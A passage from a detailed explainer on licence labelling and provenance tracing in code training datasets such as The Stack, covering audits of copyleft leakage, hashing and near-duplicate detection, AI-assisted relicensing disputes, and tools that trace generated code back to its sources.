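ScanCode is fairly accurate on the files it reads. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues collected 6.9 million distinct documents with licence-like names from the Software Heritage archive and checked a random 8,102 by hand. Of these, 4,608 contained the full text of a single licence, and ScanCode got 121 of them wrong, or about 2.7%. That figure is approximate because the two reviewers agreed only moderately on what counted as a mistake, even after discussing their differences. It also can't be converted into an error rate for source files, because one misread licence file can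 mislabel thousands of files in the directories below it, or none.

Some of the errors the reviewers found would matter a good deal in The Stack. In 42 documents, they found a licence for which ScanCode had no identifier. If ScanCode finds nothing in such a document, The Stack labels the code it covers `no_license` and includes that code in the dataset, even if the author's terms forbid copying. In another case, ScanCode mistook a long list of credits with no licence information for a public domain dedication, and The Stack treats public domain code as permissive.

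The best-known check of the source files themselves predates versions 2 and 3 of The Stack. In *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024) examined 514 million files from six public datasets, two of which, The Stack v1 and RedPajama, were supposed to contain only permissively licensed code. They also downloaded 35 million files from GitHub projects under the GPL or the AGPL, a related copyleft licence, taking up to 10,000 projects for each of 32 languages. They counted the files in each dataset whose content hash, a short fingerprint of the exact content, matched a copyleft file's. They also searched each file's opening comment for copyleft licence statements.

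| Dataset | Files | Exact matches with copyleft projects | Copyleft statement in first comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | 262.7 million | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| RedPajama | 28.8 million | 5.5% | 0.05% |
| GitHub-Code | 115.1 million | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| CodeClippy | 71.1 million | 11.2% | 4.0% |
| CodeParrot | 18.7 million | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| The Pile | 18.0 million | 22.8% | 4.6% |

The Stack v1 had 16.1 million exact matches with the copyleft collection, but these aren't necessarily licence violations. A GPL project can lawfully copy an MIT-licensed file, which produces the same match as an MIT project copying a GPL file. GitHub-Code, which doesn't filter by licence, had a lower share of matches than The Stack, so the share of matches is a poor measure of how well a licence filter works. The 16.1 million figure also undercounts shared files, because the copyleft collection was only a sample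 and changing a file's indentation is enough to prevent an exact match.

The comments are better evidence, because they are part of the file and usually state the author's own terms. They suggest that filtering by repository removed most copyleft code, since the two filtered datasets had much lower rates than the other four. Even so, about 2.07 million files in The Stack v1 had a copyleft statement in their first comment, like Ana's `crc.c`. Some of these may be harmless. Older versions of the JavaScript library jQuery, for instance, open with a comment that offers a choice between MIT and the GPL. But searching comments for copyleft statements takes little compute compared with training a model, and it would catch many of the files that the directory rule wrongly accepts.

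Katzy and colleagues also found 5.07 million files in The Stack v1 whose first comment contained other wording about ownership or copying. They describe such comments as discouraging copying, and some clearly do, such as a company notice in RedPajama that prohibits reproduction without consent. But one of their search phrases was "following conditions are met", which appears in the standard BSD licence, so the count probably includes many files whose authors explicitly allowed redistribution.

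In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) later used World of Code, a research archive that covers most public repositories and their histories, to find the earliest known project to contain each file in version 2. For 60.9 million files, this project differed from the one named in The Stack, and they compared the two projects' licences.

The Stack classed about 23.1 million of these files as permissive, but the earlier project had no licence for 44% of them and a restrictive licence for 4%. Of the 37.8 million files that The Stack classed as having no licence, 25% came from an earlier project with a permissive licence and 5% from one with a restrictive licence. In total, about 2.9 million files, or 0.5% of the 583 million examined, traced back to restrictively licensed projects.

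These figures are also only approximate error rates, because Jahanshahi and Mockus compared the licences of whole projects, and a single file can have its own terms. The earliest project in an archive may itself be a copy of something older. But the result shows that both labels are unreliable for code copied between projects, and that files labelled `no_license` include both permissive and restricted code. No comparable audit of version 3 seems to have appeared yet.

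### The dispute over code without a licence

The decision to include unlicensed files matters because most public repositories have no detectable licence. In the version 1 crawl, the share was about 82%. The version 2 figure of 96.93% is the share of repositories with no licence record in GHArchive, before ScanCode had examined any files, so it is not comparable with the 82%. The equivalent share in version 1 was about 81%. Developers' habits are unlikely to have changed that much in a little over a year, so the increase probably reflects differences in how the two teams matched the records to repositories.

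The main objection is that these authors have given nobody permission to use their code, and Jahanshahi and Mockus say that including it raises significant concerns. In *Legal issue(s)*, a post on the dataset's discussion page, the developer valknight made the same complaint about a personal website with no open-source licence and asked Hugging Face to stop distributing all copies of the dataset until the site's code was removed. Hugging Face replied with a link to its opt-out form. valknight filled it in, but pointed out that the request would affect only the next release and that anyone could still download an older one.

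That reply didn't address valknight's objection that Hugging Face had needed permission in the first place, because the form only offers removal afterwards. Other developers have argued more generally that copyright is not an opt-out system. Defenders of the dataset answer that an open corpus with a removal process is better than companies training on the same code in secret. Critics call this a false choice, since builders could ask for consent. Asking the owners of a hundred million repositories is hardly practical, but builders can also leave out unlicensed code, as version 1 did.

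A better defence is that training on public code may not require a licence, but this does little to justify version 3, where Hugging Face publishes the files themselves.

The rule is also hard to defend as a way of respecting developers' wishes. The method excludes code if its developer wrote "all rights reserved" in a form that ScanCode recognises as a proprietary licence, but includes code if its developer wrote nothing, although both developers have kept the same rights. Lozhkov and colleagues left out commercially licensed code because its creators hadn't intended commercial use, and there is no obvious reason to assume that developers who stated no terms intended it.

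A participant in the NixOS forum thread *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"* also objected that builders leave users to match licences to files, and argued that this alone is reason enough to opt out. The licence names listed for each file in version 3 address only part of this complaint. The labels also let users apply a stricter rule than Hugging Face does, by keeping only the files marked `permissive` to exclude unlicensed code. Users have to do this filtering themselves, because Hugging Face's example code for loading the training set includes both permissive and unlicensed files.

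## How the origin of a file is traced

The licence labels in The Stack depend on where its builders found a file, so a copied file is labelled with the licence of the project that copied it. Correcting such a label requires finding the project that first published the file, which researchers do mainly by comparing file fingerprints. This method works very well for exact copies and less well for edited ones, and it fails for completely rewritten code.

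### Content hashes

Git, the program most developers use to record their commits, computes a file's content hash with SHA-1, a function that turns an input of any length into 40 hexadecimal digits. Before hashing, Git puts a header in front of the content, consisting of the word `blob` (Git's name for a file's content), a space, the content's length in bytes and a null byte. For a twelve-byte file, it hashes `blob 12`, a null byte and then the twelve bytes.

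| File content | Length | Plain SHA-1 begins | Git's hash begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hello world` and a line break | 12 bytes | `22596363` | `3b18e512` |
| `hello world` | 11 bytes | `2aae6c35` | `95d09f2b` |

Git computes a file's hash from its contents, so changing even one invisible character produces a completely different hash. The file's name, date and owner have no effect. Git gives the same file the same hash in every project that contains it, so a researcher can recognise the file from a list of hashes without having the text. Two different files practically never share a hash by accident, although researchers constructed such a pair on purpose in 2017.

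Hugging Face describes the hash in The Stack v3 as the SHA-1 of the text after conversion to UTF-8, the usual modern text encoding, and does not mention the header that git adds before hashing. To look up a file in an archive that uses git's hashes, a user would have to compute a new hash from the text. That hash will not match the archive's if redaction or the conversion to UTF-8 changed the file. The conversion would change an old source file in a Japanese encoding, for example.

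### From files to directories and commits

Software Heritage gives every file, directory and commit in its archive an identifier. A file's identifier looks like `swh:1:cnt:94a9ed02…`, where `1` is the version of the scheme, `cnt` means file content and the rest is a SHA-1 hash. Directory identifiers have `dir` in place of `cnt`, and commit identifiers have `rev`.

Serafini and Zacchiroli (2022), in *Efficient Prior Publication Identification for Open Source Code*, explain how these identifiers depend on each other. The identifier of a directory is a hash of the names and identifiers of everything in it. The identifier of a commit covers the project's top directory, the commits before it, and the author, date and message. Computer scientists call this a Merkle structure. If Ana changes one character in the checksum routine she copied into her router project, the change works its way upwards:

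```
commit                     new identifier
└── router-test/           new identifier
    ├── LICENSE            same
    ├── main.py            same
    ├── vendor/            new identifier
    │   └── crc.c          new identifier (one character changed)
    └── docs/              same
```

Serafini and Zacchiroli used this structure to build a scanner that finds which parts of a company's code somebody has already published. The scanner first looks up the top directory in the archive. If the archive has it, it must also have everything inside, so the scanner stops. If not, the scanner looks up each item in the directory and repeats the process further down. On 16,845 public projects, it looked up only 15.4% of files and directories on average, and it took less than a second per project for 95% of them. The archive held 12 billion distinct files at the time.

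A match shows that the same content was already public, but not who wrote it or on what terms. Once Ana changes one character in `crc.c`, the scanner reports the file as unknown, just as it would code she wrote herself.

A git commit contains an author and a date, but git takes both from the developer's computer, where anyone can change them. If a developer commits a routine copied from someone else, git names that developer as the author. The date on which an archive first collected a file is harder to fake. Software Heritage publishes these dates with its graph of files and commits. Such a date shows only that the file was public by then, since the archive may have visited the project years after the file appeared.

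### Finding edited copies

To find copies that have changed, dataset builders measure how far two files overlap. They split each file into tokens (roughly, words and numbers) and list every run of five consecutive tokens. The Jaccard similarity of files A and B is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two files together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity of two files is 1 if they contain the same runs and 0 if they share none. For The Stack v3, Hugging Face counts two files as near-duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.7.

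Suppose `crc.c` has 104 tokens and therefore 100 runs of five, all different. Changing a token in the middle alters the five runs that contain it. The old and new versions then share 95 runs and have 105 different runs between them, so their similarity is 95/105, or about 0.90.

| Edit to the 104-token file | Shared runs | Different runs in total | Similarity | Near-duplicate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
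| One token changed | 95 | 105 | 0.90 | yes |
| Three tokens changed, far apart | 85 | 115 | 0.74 | yes |
| Four tokens changed, far apart | 80 | 120 | 0.67 | no |
| One variable renamed in ten places, far apart | 50 | 150 | 0.33 | no |

Four small edits are enough to hide the copying of a short file, and renaming a single variable that appears in ten places may also hide it. Copying a longer file takes more edits to hide. In a file with 1,000 runs, the same renaming leaves a similarity of 0.90.

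Nobody can calculate the Jaccard similarity of every pair of files in a large corpus, because a billion files would need about 500 quadrillion comparisons. Builders therefore estimate it with MinHash. A hash function assigns each run an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each file. Each distinct run in two files is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the files' minimums match only if that run is in both. The probability of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity.

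Hugging Face repeats this with 256 different functions, so each file ends up with a signature of 256 numbers. Two files with a similarity of 0.90 should agree on about 230 of them, and two files exactly at the threshold on about 179. The estimate has a standard error of about 0.03 near the threshold, so the method will sometimes misjudge files there. Locality-sensitive hashing then sorts files into buckets by parts of their signatures, and the program compares only files that share a bucket.

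Finally, the program joins all linked pairs into clusters, which can produce chains. Suppose someone changes three tokens in a copy of the 104-token file, and someone else changes three different tokens in a copy of that version. Each copy has a similarity of 0.74 to the version before it, but the first and last versions share only 70 of 130 runs, or 0.54, and could still end up in the same cluster. Hugging Face says version 3 has "no false positives" because it checks the similarities. Checking pairs alone wouldn't prevent chains, and the documentation describes the check in one place as part of selecting pairs and in another as a step after clustering.

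Version 2 compared files only within a single language, while version 3 also compares them across languages. This helps with C header files, for example, which a language detector may label as C in one project and C++ in another. In both versions, high similarity shows that two files are related, but not which came first.

### What The Stack v3 records

Hugging Face supplies several fields from which a user can trace a file:

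| Field | What it contains | What a user still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| `repo_path`, `file_path` | The project on GitHub and the file's place in it | Whether the file began there |
| `commit_id` | The exact commit that Hugging Face downloaded | Which earlier commit added the file |
| `content_id` | The SHA-1 of the text | Where edited copies are |
| `file_timestamp` | The file's modification time | When somebody wrote the file |
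| `detected_licenses` | The names of the licences that ScanCode found | Who holds the copyright |

The timestamp probably shows when the project last changed, rather than when the individual file did. Hugging Face downloaded each project as a single archive file, and git normally stamps every file in such an archive with the time of the latest commit.

In the full corpus, Hugging Face also lists all the repositories that contain each exact file and gives the number of its near-duplicate cluster. This is a good record of where copies are, but it doesn't show how they got there, because Hugging Face collected no commit history. The corpus has no author field either. Anyone can use the repository and cluster fields to trace a redacted file in the training set to its raw version in the full corpus.

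Hugging Face's *the stack v2* lists Software Heritage identifiers for the file, its directory, the commit and the state of the repository, so a user can look up the origin even after the project has disappeared from GitHub. Version 3 points only to GitHub. But Software Heritage identifies commits by their git hashes, so a user can put `swh:1:rev:` in front of a version 3 commit identifier and check whether the archive has a copy.

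For the training set, Hugging Face keeps one file from each near-duplicate cluster, choosing the one whose repository has the most stars. It breaks ties by the number of forks, then by whether the licence is permissive, and finally by which repository is oldest.

Suppose a developer published a parser in 2014 without a licence, in a project that now has 12 stars. In 2019 someone copied it into a toolkit and put the whole toolkit under an MIT licence, and the toolkit now has 3,400 stars. Hugging Face would keep the toolkit's copy because it has more stars, and the parser would appear in the training set as the toolkit's MIT-licensed code. Stars also outrank licences, so an unlicensed copy with 13 stars would replace an MIT-licensed one with 12. The rule could never select a GPL original, but it could select a copy of one in an MIT project.

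Among near-duplicates, the copy from the repository with the most stars can't be much better for training than the others, because the files are almost identical, even if popular projects are more likely to maintain their code. Jahanshahi and Mockus also write that stars and forks appear ineffective for selecting good training data, citing an earlier BigCode study. Ranking by repository age first would identify the right project more often, but age is only a rough guide. A ten-year-old project may have copied the file last week, and only its commit history would show that.

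### Tracing files to their earliest commit

For version 2, Jahanshahi and Mockus consulted that history in World of Code, which contains more than 26 billion distinct files. World of Code compares a project's directories before and after each commit to show which files the commit added and which it replaced. To find a file's earliest project, Jahanshahi and Mockus looked up its git hash and sorted by date the commits that had introduced it.

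They did this for two lists of files from version 2, called "full" and "smol". The smol list covers 17 programming languages and is more heavily deduplicated. The full list has 583 million of the more than three billion files in version 2, so it is probably the larger of the two training sets rather than the whole dataset.

| | Full list | Smol list |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct files | 582.9 million | 87.2 million |
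| Files found in more than one project | 90.3 million (15.5%) | 9.8 million (11.3%) |
| Of those, files with a different origin from the one in The Stack | 60.9 million (67.4%) | 6.1 million (61.8%) |
| Of those, files whose licence category also differs | 22.5 million (36.9%) | 1.7 million (27.4%) |
| Of those, files that came from a project with a restrictive licence | 2.89 million (12.9%) | 0.29 million (17.2%) |
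| Restrictive origin as a share of all files | 0.50% | 0.33% |

The 67.4% follows from the counts; a summary in the paper gives 64.41%, evidently a misprint. Jahanshahi and Mockus emphasise the 12.9%, but this alarming-sounding figure is a share of only the files whose origin and licence category both differ. The last row, calculated from the same counts, better shows how much of the dataset is affected.

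The problem of attribution is much larger than this half a per cent. By this method, The Stack lists the wrong project for about 10% of the files in the full list. For 11.8 million of these, both projects have permissive licences, so the permissive label is still correct, which is what matters to most users. But the notice that the licence requires users to keep may be in the other project, and anyone who relies on The Stack's record could credit the person who copied the code.

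These figures could be too low or too high. World of Code matches only exact copies, so a GPL file that a developer copied and changed by one character would count as the developer's own work. In the other direction, a project that changed its name or owner might look like two projects, and a wrong commit date can make a copy seem older than the original. Jahanshahi and Mockus couldn't link about 2.5% of the files to any commit. They also found that only 26% of the smol list was in the full list, although it should have been a subset, so the difference between 0.50% and 0.33% is weak evidence of the effect of deduplication.

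Version 3 may have fewer copies of this kind, because Hugging Face downloaded forks only if they had at least five stars. However, GitHub records copying only when a developer forks a project, not when they paste a file into a new one.

### Old versions with known vulnerabilities

Commit history also shows later changes to a file. In a random sample of the full list, Jahanshahi and Mockus found that 17.3% of files had a newer version somewhere, which corresponds to about 101 million files. Many of these were probably copies that developers had not updated after the original authors fixed a fault. Half of the updates dated from June 2020 or earlier, more than three years before the cutoff for version 2.

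To find security fixes, the messages of the commits that replaced these files were searched for CVE numbers, which identify known vulnerabilities in a public catalogue. In the smol list, 19,944 files, or about one in 4,400, had a newer version from a commit that mentioned at least one CVE number. Together, the commits mentioned 6,947 different vulnerabilities.

The list may not contain 6,947 working vulnerabilities, though the paper's abstract comes close to saying it does. A commit that fixes a vulnerability often changes tests and other harmless files, and the search counts them all. The search also misses the many security fixes that don't mention a CVE number. A manual review of a few hundred of the 19,944 files would have shown which error is larger. The only manual check in the paper concerns ordinary bug fixes, which were identified from words such as "fix" and "error". Of 20 random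 commits, three were not clearly bug fixes.

There is no comparable count for the full list. Jahanshahi and Mockus sampled one commit in 128 and suggest multiplying the results by 128, but this overcounts files because a widely copied file has many chances to enter the sample. It would give 649 million updated files, more than the list contains.

They propose automatically replacing outdated files with their newer versions, which would take little work because the hashes already link the two. They acknowledge that a newer version can contain new faults. It can also have a different licence, so a builder who updated files this way would have to check the licences again. They also infer that the 58% of files that nobody ever changed are probably little used and of low quality. They admit that this is speculative, and a short script that does its job may never need a second version.

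### Code rewritten by AI

All these methods look for text that has survived copying. None had survived in the case of chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding, which became the subject of a dispute in March 2026. Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, a weak copyleft licence, and Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. On 2 March, Blanchard released version 7.0.0, which he had rewritten with Anthropic's model Claude, under the same name but with an MIT licence. Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, because they knew the old code well and "adding a fancy code generator" gave them no new rights.

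Blanchard replied that he had compared releases using JPlag, a code plagiarism detector, and found chardet 7.0.0 at most 1.29% similar to the release before it, as Willison (2026) reports in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*. Other releases were mostly 80% to 93% similar to one another. Blanchard had started in an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code. But Willison found that Claude had looked at one file from the old version, a list of character sets. He also pointed out that the model had very likely seen chardet in training.

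A low similarity score doesn't settle whether the new code is a derived work. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) gives the example of a translation into Lisp, a very different programming language, which would share little text with the original but which most people would still call derived. Chardet itself began as a translation that Pilgrim made by hand from a Mozilla library. A hash would have missed that connection too, so this gap in provenance existed before AI made rewriting easy enough for many more people to do.

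Blanchard seems to have the better legal argument so far. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the GPL and LGPL, wrote in late March that he saw no basis for requiring version 7.0.0 to be under the LGPL, because nobody had identified any protected expression that survived from earlier versions. Willison also leans towards accepting the rewrite, but calls the arguments on both sides credible. No court appears to have considered the case.

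According to chardet's *Changelog*, Blanchard changed the licence again on 24 March, from MIT to 0BSD, which doesn't even require attribution, and declared that the change also applied to the earlier 7.x releases. The entry for 7.0.0 now describes it as a 0BSD release, although its licence was MIT when it came out. In July, Anavi (2026) proposed in *python3-chardet* that the Yocto Project, which makes tools for building embedded Linux systems, upgrade from version 6 to version 7.4.3. Relying on the latest commit message about the licence file, Anavi described the licence change as one from MIT to 0BSD, but another developer pointed out that the licence of version 6 was "clearly LGPL". The project rejected the upgrade. One of its developers had noted in May that the Linux distributions Debian and Fedora were also avoiding version 7.

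A corpus builder would be less likely to notice the problem. Hugging Face finished its crawl for The Stack v3 in August 2025, when chardet was still under the LGPL, so the method would have excluded it. In a new crawl, ScanCode would detect the 0BSD licence and the same method would accept the code. The new files would have different hashes, and they share so little text with the old ones that they would almost certainly not be near-duplicates.

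Other developers say that people are deliberately using AI to hide where code came from. Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's recent Macs, announced in November 2026 that it was moving all its code from MIT to the GPL. Its developers complained that people had taken unfinished code from their personal repositories and published it either without attribution or "lazily rewritten with LLM assistance to obfuscate its origin", according to a statement in Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026). Prakash (2026) reports the same accusation in an article with the same title. The statement doesn't identify the people or the code, so outsiders can't easily check the accusation.

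Asahi's developers also say the MIT licence explicitly allows this behaviour. That is only partly true, because publishing the code without attribution breaks the licence's notice condition. The GPL makes ordinary copying easier to spot, since modified source code has to be public. It helps much less against a thorough rewrite, because Asahi would still have to show that the new code was derived from its own code.

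Some rewrites don't start from source code. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening* (2026) describes how the developer Brandon Thomas used Claude to produce early replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, and released them under permissive licences. Copyright still prevents people from copying Adobe's code, and it never gave Adobe a monopoly on what its programs do, so the article goes too far in concluding that copyright protection for commercial software is now effectively moot. For a dataset builder, such projects may be less of a worry than chardet, because a developer who never had the original source is less likely to have copied it.

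The best evidence of where rewritten code came from is a record of how it was produced. Blanchard kept the plan for the rewrite in chardet's repository, and Willison could tell from it that Claude had read the old list of character sets. The changelog also marks each change made "via Claude". The Stack v3 has no field for this information. Hugging Face marks files in the full corpus as "generated", but the tool it uses looks for the output of conventional programs, such as compressed JavaScript, and Hugging Face warns that it may be unreliable. A developer who rewrites code to conceal its source is also unlikely to keep a record of the rewrite.

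## How licence notices and origins are lost in models and applications

The licence notice, which includes the author's name, rarely reaches the people who end up using the code, even when a dataset lists the right project and licence for a file. Some notices disappear when a builder assembles the dataset, and most of the rest disappear when somebody trains a model on it. Researchers and companies have built tools that try to recover the source of a model's output by searching for code that resembles it.

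### From a licence file to generated code

Ana's MIT notice is in the `LICENSE` file in the top-level folder of her router project, and `main.py` doesn't repeat it. A dataset builder who copies `main.py` into a corpus records "MIT" and the project's address. The code is separated from the line "Copyright 2021 Ana" unless the builder also copies the licence file and keeps the two together.

The discussion thread in which valknight objected to unlicensed code also contains a complaint that The Stack v2 drops the attribution most permissive licences require, and that the makers of a dataset can't ignore the terms themselves and leave users to put the notices back. This objection is stronger for version 3, where Hugging Face distributes the text of each file but only the address of its notice, than for version 2, which contains only file identifiers.

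Training also removes the record of where code came from. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on data provenance, explains that a model's parameters don't link back to its training data by default. The model may still reproduce ten lines of `main.py`, but a programmer who accepts them gets no licence notice and no indication that the code came with one.

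### An audit of datasets, models and applications

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues measured how often licence notices are kept in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). They studied the licence on each dataset or model as a whole, not the notices in individual source files, and included datasets of every kind, not only code.

The researchers began with the 1.92 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025. They kept those that at least one user had "liked" and added the models these were built on. They read the names of the training datasets from the models' descriptions, then searched GitHub for Python programs with at least one star that load these models. This gave them 124,278 chains, each consisting of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. In 28,724 chains, all three were labelled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause.

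They used ScanCode to search everything in those permissive chains for the full licence text and a copyright line naming a rights holder.

| | Number | Has licence text | Has copyright line | Has both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Of the permissively labelled datasets, 96.5% lack the licence text. Jewitt and colleagues call this "permissive washing", though the phrase suggests an intent to mislead, which they didn't test for. Well-known publishers do no better. Among 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most followed organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both the licence text and a copyright line. In the sample, 907 applications use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model that lacks the licence text.

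The likely cause is the design of the two sites. On Hugging Face, an uploader names a licence in the README's metadata and the site displays it as a tag, whereas GitHub users conventionally add a licence file. But the table exaggerates the difference, because Jewitt and colleagues took the labels of datasets and models from these tags and the labels of applications from the applications' own files. An application therefore needed licence information in its files to enter the permissive group, while a dataset or model needed only a tag. The figures for the whole sample are a fairer comparison. About 60% of applications have a licence file, against 3.5% of datasets and 6.6% of models.

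They then took the few datasets and models that had both the licence text and a copyright line, and searched for that line in the models and applications built on them. It appeared in 16 of 58 pairings of a dataset with a model (27.59%) and in 121 of 2,104 pairings of a model with an application (5.75%). With only 58 cases, the true rate for models could plausibly be between about 18% and 40%. The search also misses reworded notices, and it may count a notice as preserved when the same company published both items and put its standard copyright line on each.

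It is unclear how many of the missing notices are breaches. A program that loads a model by name usually downloads it from Hugging Face when it runs, so the program's repository contains no copy of the model. Permissive licences require notices on copies, and a developer doesn't have to reproduce the notices of libraries that users install separately. A developer who ships the model inside a product, such as a phone app, does have to include the notice, but the audit doesn't count these cases separately. Whether a model must carry the notices of its training dataset depends on whether it is a copy or derivative of that data, which is unsettled. The 5.75% figure is therefore good evidence that application developers seldom give credit, but much weaker evidence that they infringe.

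### Does a missing notice cancel the permission?

Jewitt and colleagues, who note that they aren't lawyers, argue that reuse without the licence text and notices may fall outside the licence and back under default copyright. The complaint about The Stack v2 makes the stronger claim that people who don't follow a licence's terms have no rights under it. Whether either reading is correct depends on who left the notice out.

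Suppose Ana had published a dataset of her own with an MIT tag and no licence file. She would not be breaching the licence, because its conditions bind the people who receive the permission. In the United States a non-exclusive licence needn't be in writing, so a tag that names a standard text is good evidence that she meant to grant its terms, and she would have a weak case against anyone who relied on it. No court appears to have ruled on a licence that consists only of a tag. The missing file is a smaller practical problem with Apache-2.0, because its text is the same for everyone and a user can add a copy. The MIT and BSD texts include a line for the year and the owner's name, and the user may not know what to write there.

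If Ana supplied her notice and somebody else removed it, *Jacobsen v. Katzer* supports treating that person as an infringer. The removal affects that person's copies but doesn't cancel Ana's offer to everyone else. The MIT licence grants permission to anyone who obtains a copy, so a later user who receives the file without the notice can restore it and rely on the licence. MIT, BSD and Apache-2.0 have no clause that ends the copyright permission after a breach, whereas version 2 of the GPL ends it automatically.

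A missing notice is best understood as breaking a condition of the licence rather than voiding the licence. It can make a particular act of copying unlawful, but the copier can usually correct the problem from then on by adding a file.

### Searching the training corpus

If a model's training data is public, software can look for the source of its output afterwards. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, do this by searching for exact matches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, sets out the steps:

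1. Split the model's output into tokens.
2. From the start of each word, find the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training corpus.
3. Trim the runs so that they don't break words.
4. Discard any run that lies inside a longer one.

The second step uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. A program can search this list the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary, without reading the whole corpus. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system can search 4.6 trillion tokens and takes 4.5 seconds per query on average.

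Exact matching works badly for code because models often change names to suit the user's program. If a model reproduces Ana's function but calls a variable `target` instead of `host`, the match breaks wherever the variable appears. Only short pieces still match, and these occur in thousands of other files.

Gurioli and colleagues built a two-stage alternative. In the first stage, a small neural network turns each piece of code in the corpus into a list of 1,024 numbers. They trained it to give similar numbers to a file and a fragment of that file, even when names in the fragment had been changed. The system converts the code-generating model's output the same way and quickly retrieves the 100 pieces of code with the most similar numbers.

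The second stage uses Winnowing, a 2003 method for detecting plagiarism. It removes spaces and comments, hashes every run of five characters, and keeps the smallest of every four consecutive hashes as a fingerprint. Any two texts that then share a run of eight characters will share at least one fingerprint. The system ranks the 100 candidates by the Jaccard similarity between their fingerprints and those of the output. Changing a name alters only the fingerprints around it, so the method tolerates edits that break an exact match.

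Each test search scored 1 if the correct source came first in the results, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and 0 if it was missing. The table shows the average scores as percentages for searches among 100,000 pieces of code.

| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Winnowing alone | Two-stage system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| 15 tokens | 31.4 | 46.0 | 35.0 |
| 30 tokens | 39.2 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
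| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| 120 tokens | 53.4 | 91.3 | 95.4 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 97.8 | 99.3 |

Sixty tokens is about six or seven lines of code, so the new system finds the source of a short function quite reliably, but no system traces a single line well. The gain over Winnowing alone is modest. The main advantage is speed, because Winnowing takes ten times as long on a corpus ten times the size, while the new system's first stage takes hardly any longer. The comparison with OLMoTrace is slightly unfair, because its scores come only from fragments put through the renaming procedure, while the other scores appear to come from a mixture in which half the fragments were.

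Accuracy in real use is probably lower. The Stack v2 has over three billion files, compared with 100,000 in the tests. Gurioli and colleagues also cut their test fragments directly from the corpus, so each one had a true source to find, while much of what a model writes has no single source. The system would return a ranked list even then. When it picked the wrong code in the tests, another AI model rated the similarity at 1.4 to 2.6 out of 5 on average, depending on length, against 3.5 to 4.9 for true sources. These averages don't fit well with the paper's description of many wrong results as "still highly similar".

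A correct match also gives only the information that the corpus recorded, so a search of The Stack v2 would repeat the wrong origins that Jahanshahi and Mockus found there.

Software Heritage hopes to supply better records through a project called CodeCommons. Di Cosmo (2025), the director of Software Heritage, described the project as having 5 million euros of French funding over 30 months. CodeCommons would collect code and the discussions around it once, for everyone who trains models. Software Heritage plans to link each file to its original repository and authors, and to offer tools for finding similar code. Gurioli and colleagues note that their system could return Software Heritage identifiers with each result, which would lead users to the commits and authors. In a May 2026 presentation, Di Cosmo (2026) still listed tools for checking the origin of AI output among the aims of CodeCommons.

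### When the training data is secret

Most leading AI companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't index it. Gurioli and colleagues say that this prevents any method from finding the sources of code after it has been generated. They ask companies to release their training data or at least a searchable index of it. The public summary that EU law requires can't replace such an index, because nobody can search the summary for a particular function.

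GitHub's code referencing feature for its assistant, Copilot, compares suggestions and the code around them, about 150 characters in total, with an index of all public repositories on the site. GitHub reports matches for less than 1% of suggestions. For suggestions that appear as a programmer types, the feature checks only those accepted without changes. When there is a match, the log gives the address of each matching file and its licence, or `NOASSERTION` if GitHub found none.

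GitHub suggests testing the feature by asking for FizzBuzz, a beginners' counting exercise, and one of the matches in its example is a file under GPL-3.0. Thousands of people have written much the same few lines independently, which doesn't require a GPL licence, so a match in such an index doesn't prove copying. Code without a match may still have been copied, because the index leaves out private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub, and the model may have trained on both.

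Users can also choose to block suggestions that match public code. That option doesn't work for Copilot's coding agent, which carries out whole tasks on its own. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent only records matches in its session log, so a developer who wants to respect the licences has to read the log.

*CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model with web access to find pages related to generated code, compares the code on those pages with the output, and looks for a licence. In 201 programming tasks, about half of them from CodeSearchNet, it retrieved 541 links, and human reviewers judged only 43 of these highly relevant. Filtering by similarity removes most of the others. The tool found a licence for 240 links and got 17 of them wrong, often because it mistook a web page's licence for that of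 the code on it. Bifolco and colleagues acknowledge that similarity doesn't prove origin. They also can't tell whether AI wrote the code on a page. If it did, the supposed source may be newer than the model.

### Asking the model for the licence

A model that can reproduce a function might also be able to name its licence. In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this on 14 models. Because most of the training data was secret, they first needed a standard for concluding that a model had copied a function rather than written it independently.

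To set a standard for identifying copied code, the researchers asked WizardCoder, an older model with public training data, to complete 10,000 Python functions that it had seen in training and 10,000 that it hadn't. Some of its answers for unseen functions were identical to the originals, so similarity alone could not prove copying. The standard they chose has four conditions: the original function has more than ten lines, it has more than a minimal number of branches, the model's answer is more than 60% similar to it, and the two share at least one identical comment. In this test, 24 answers met all four conditions, and all were for functions that WizardCoder had seen. The standard is strict and surely misses some copying, especially if a model drops the comments.

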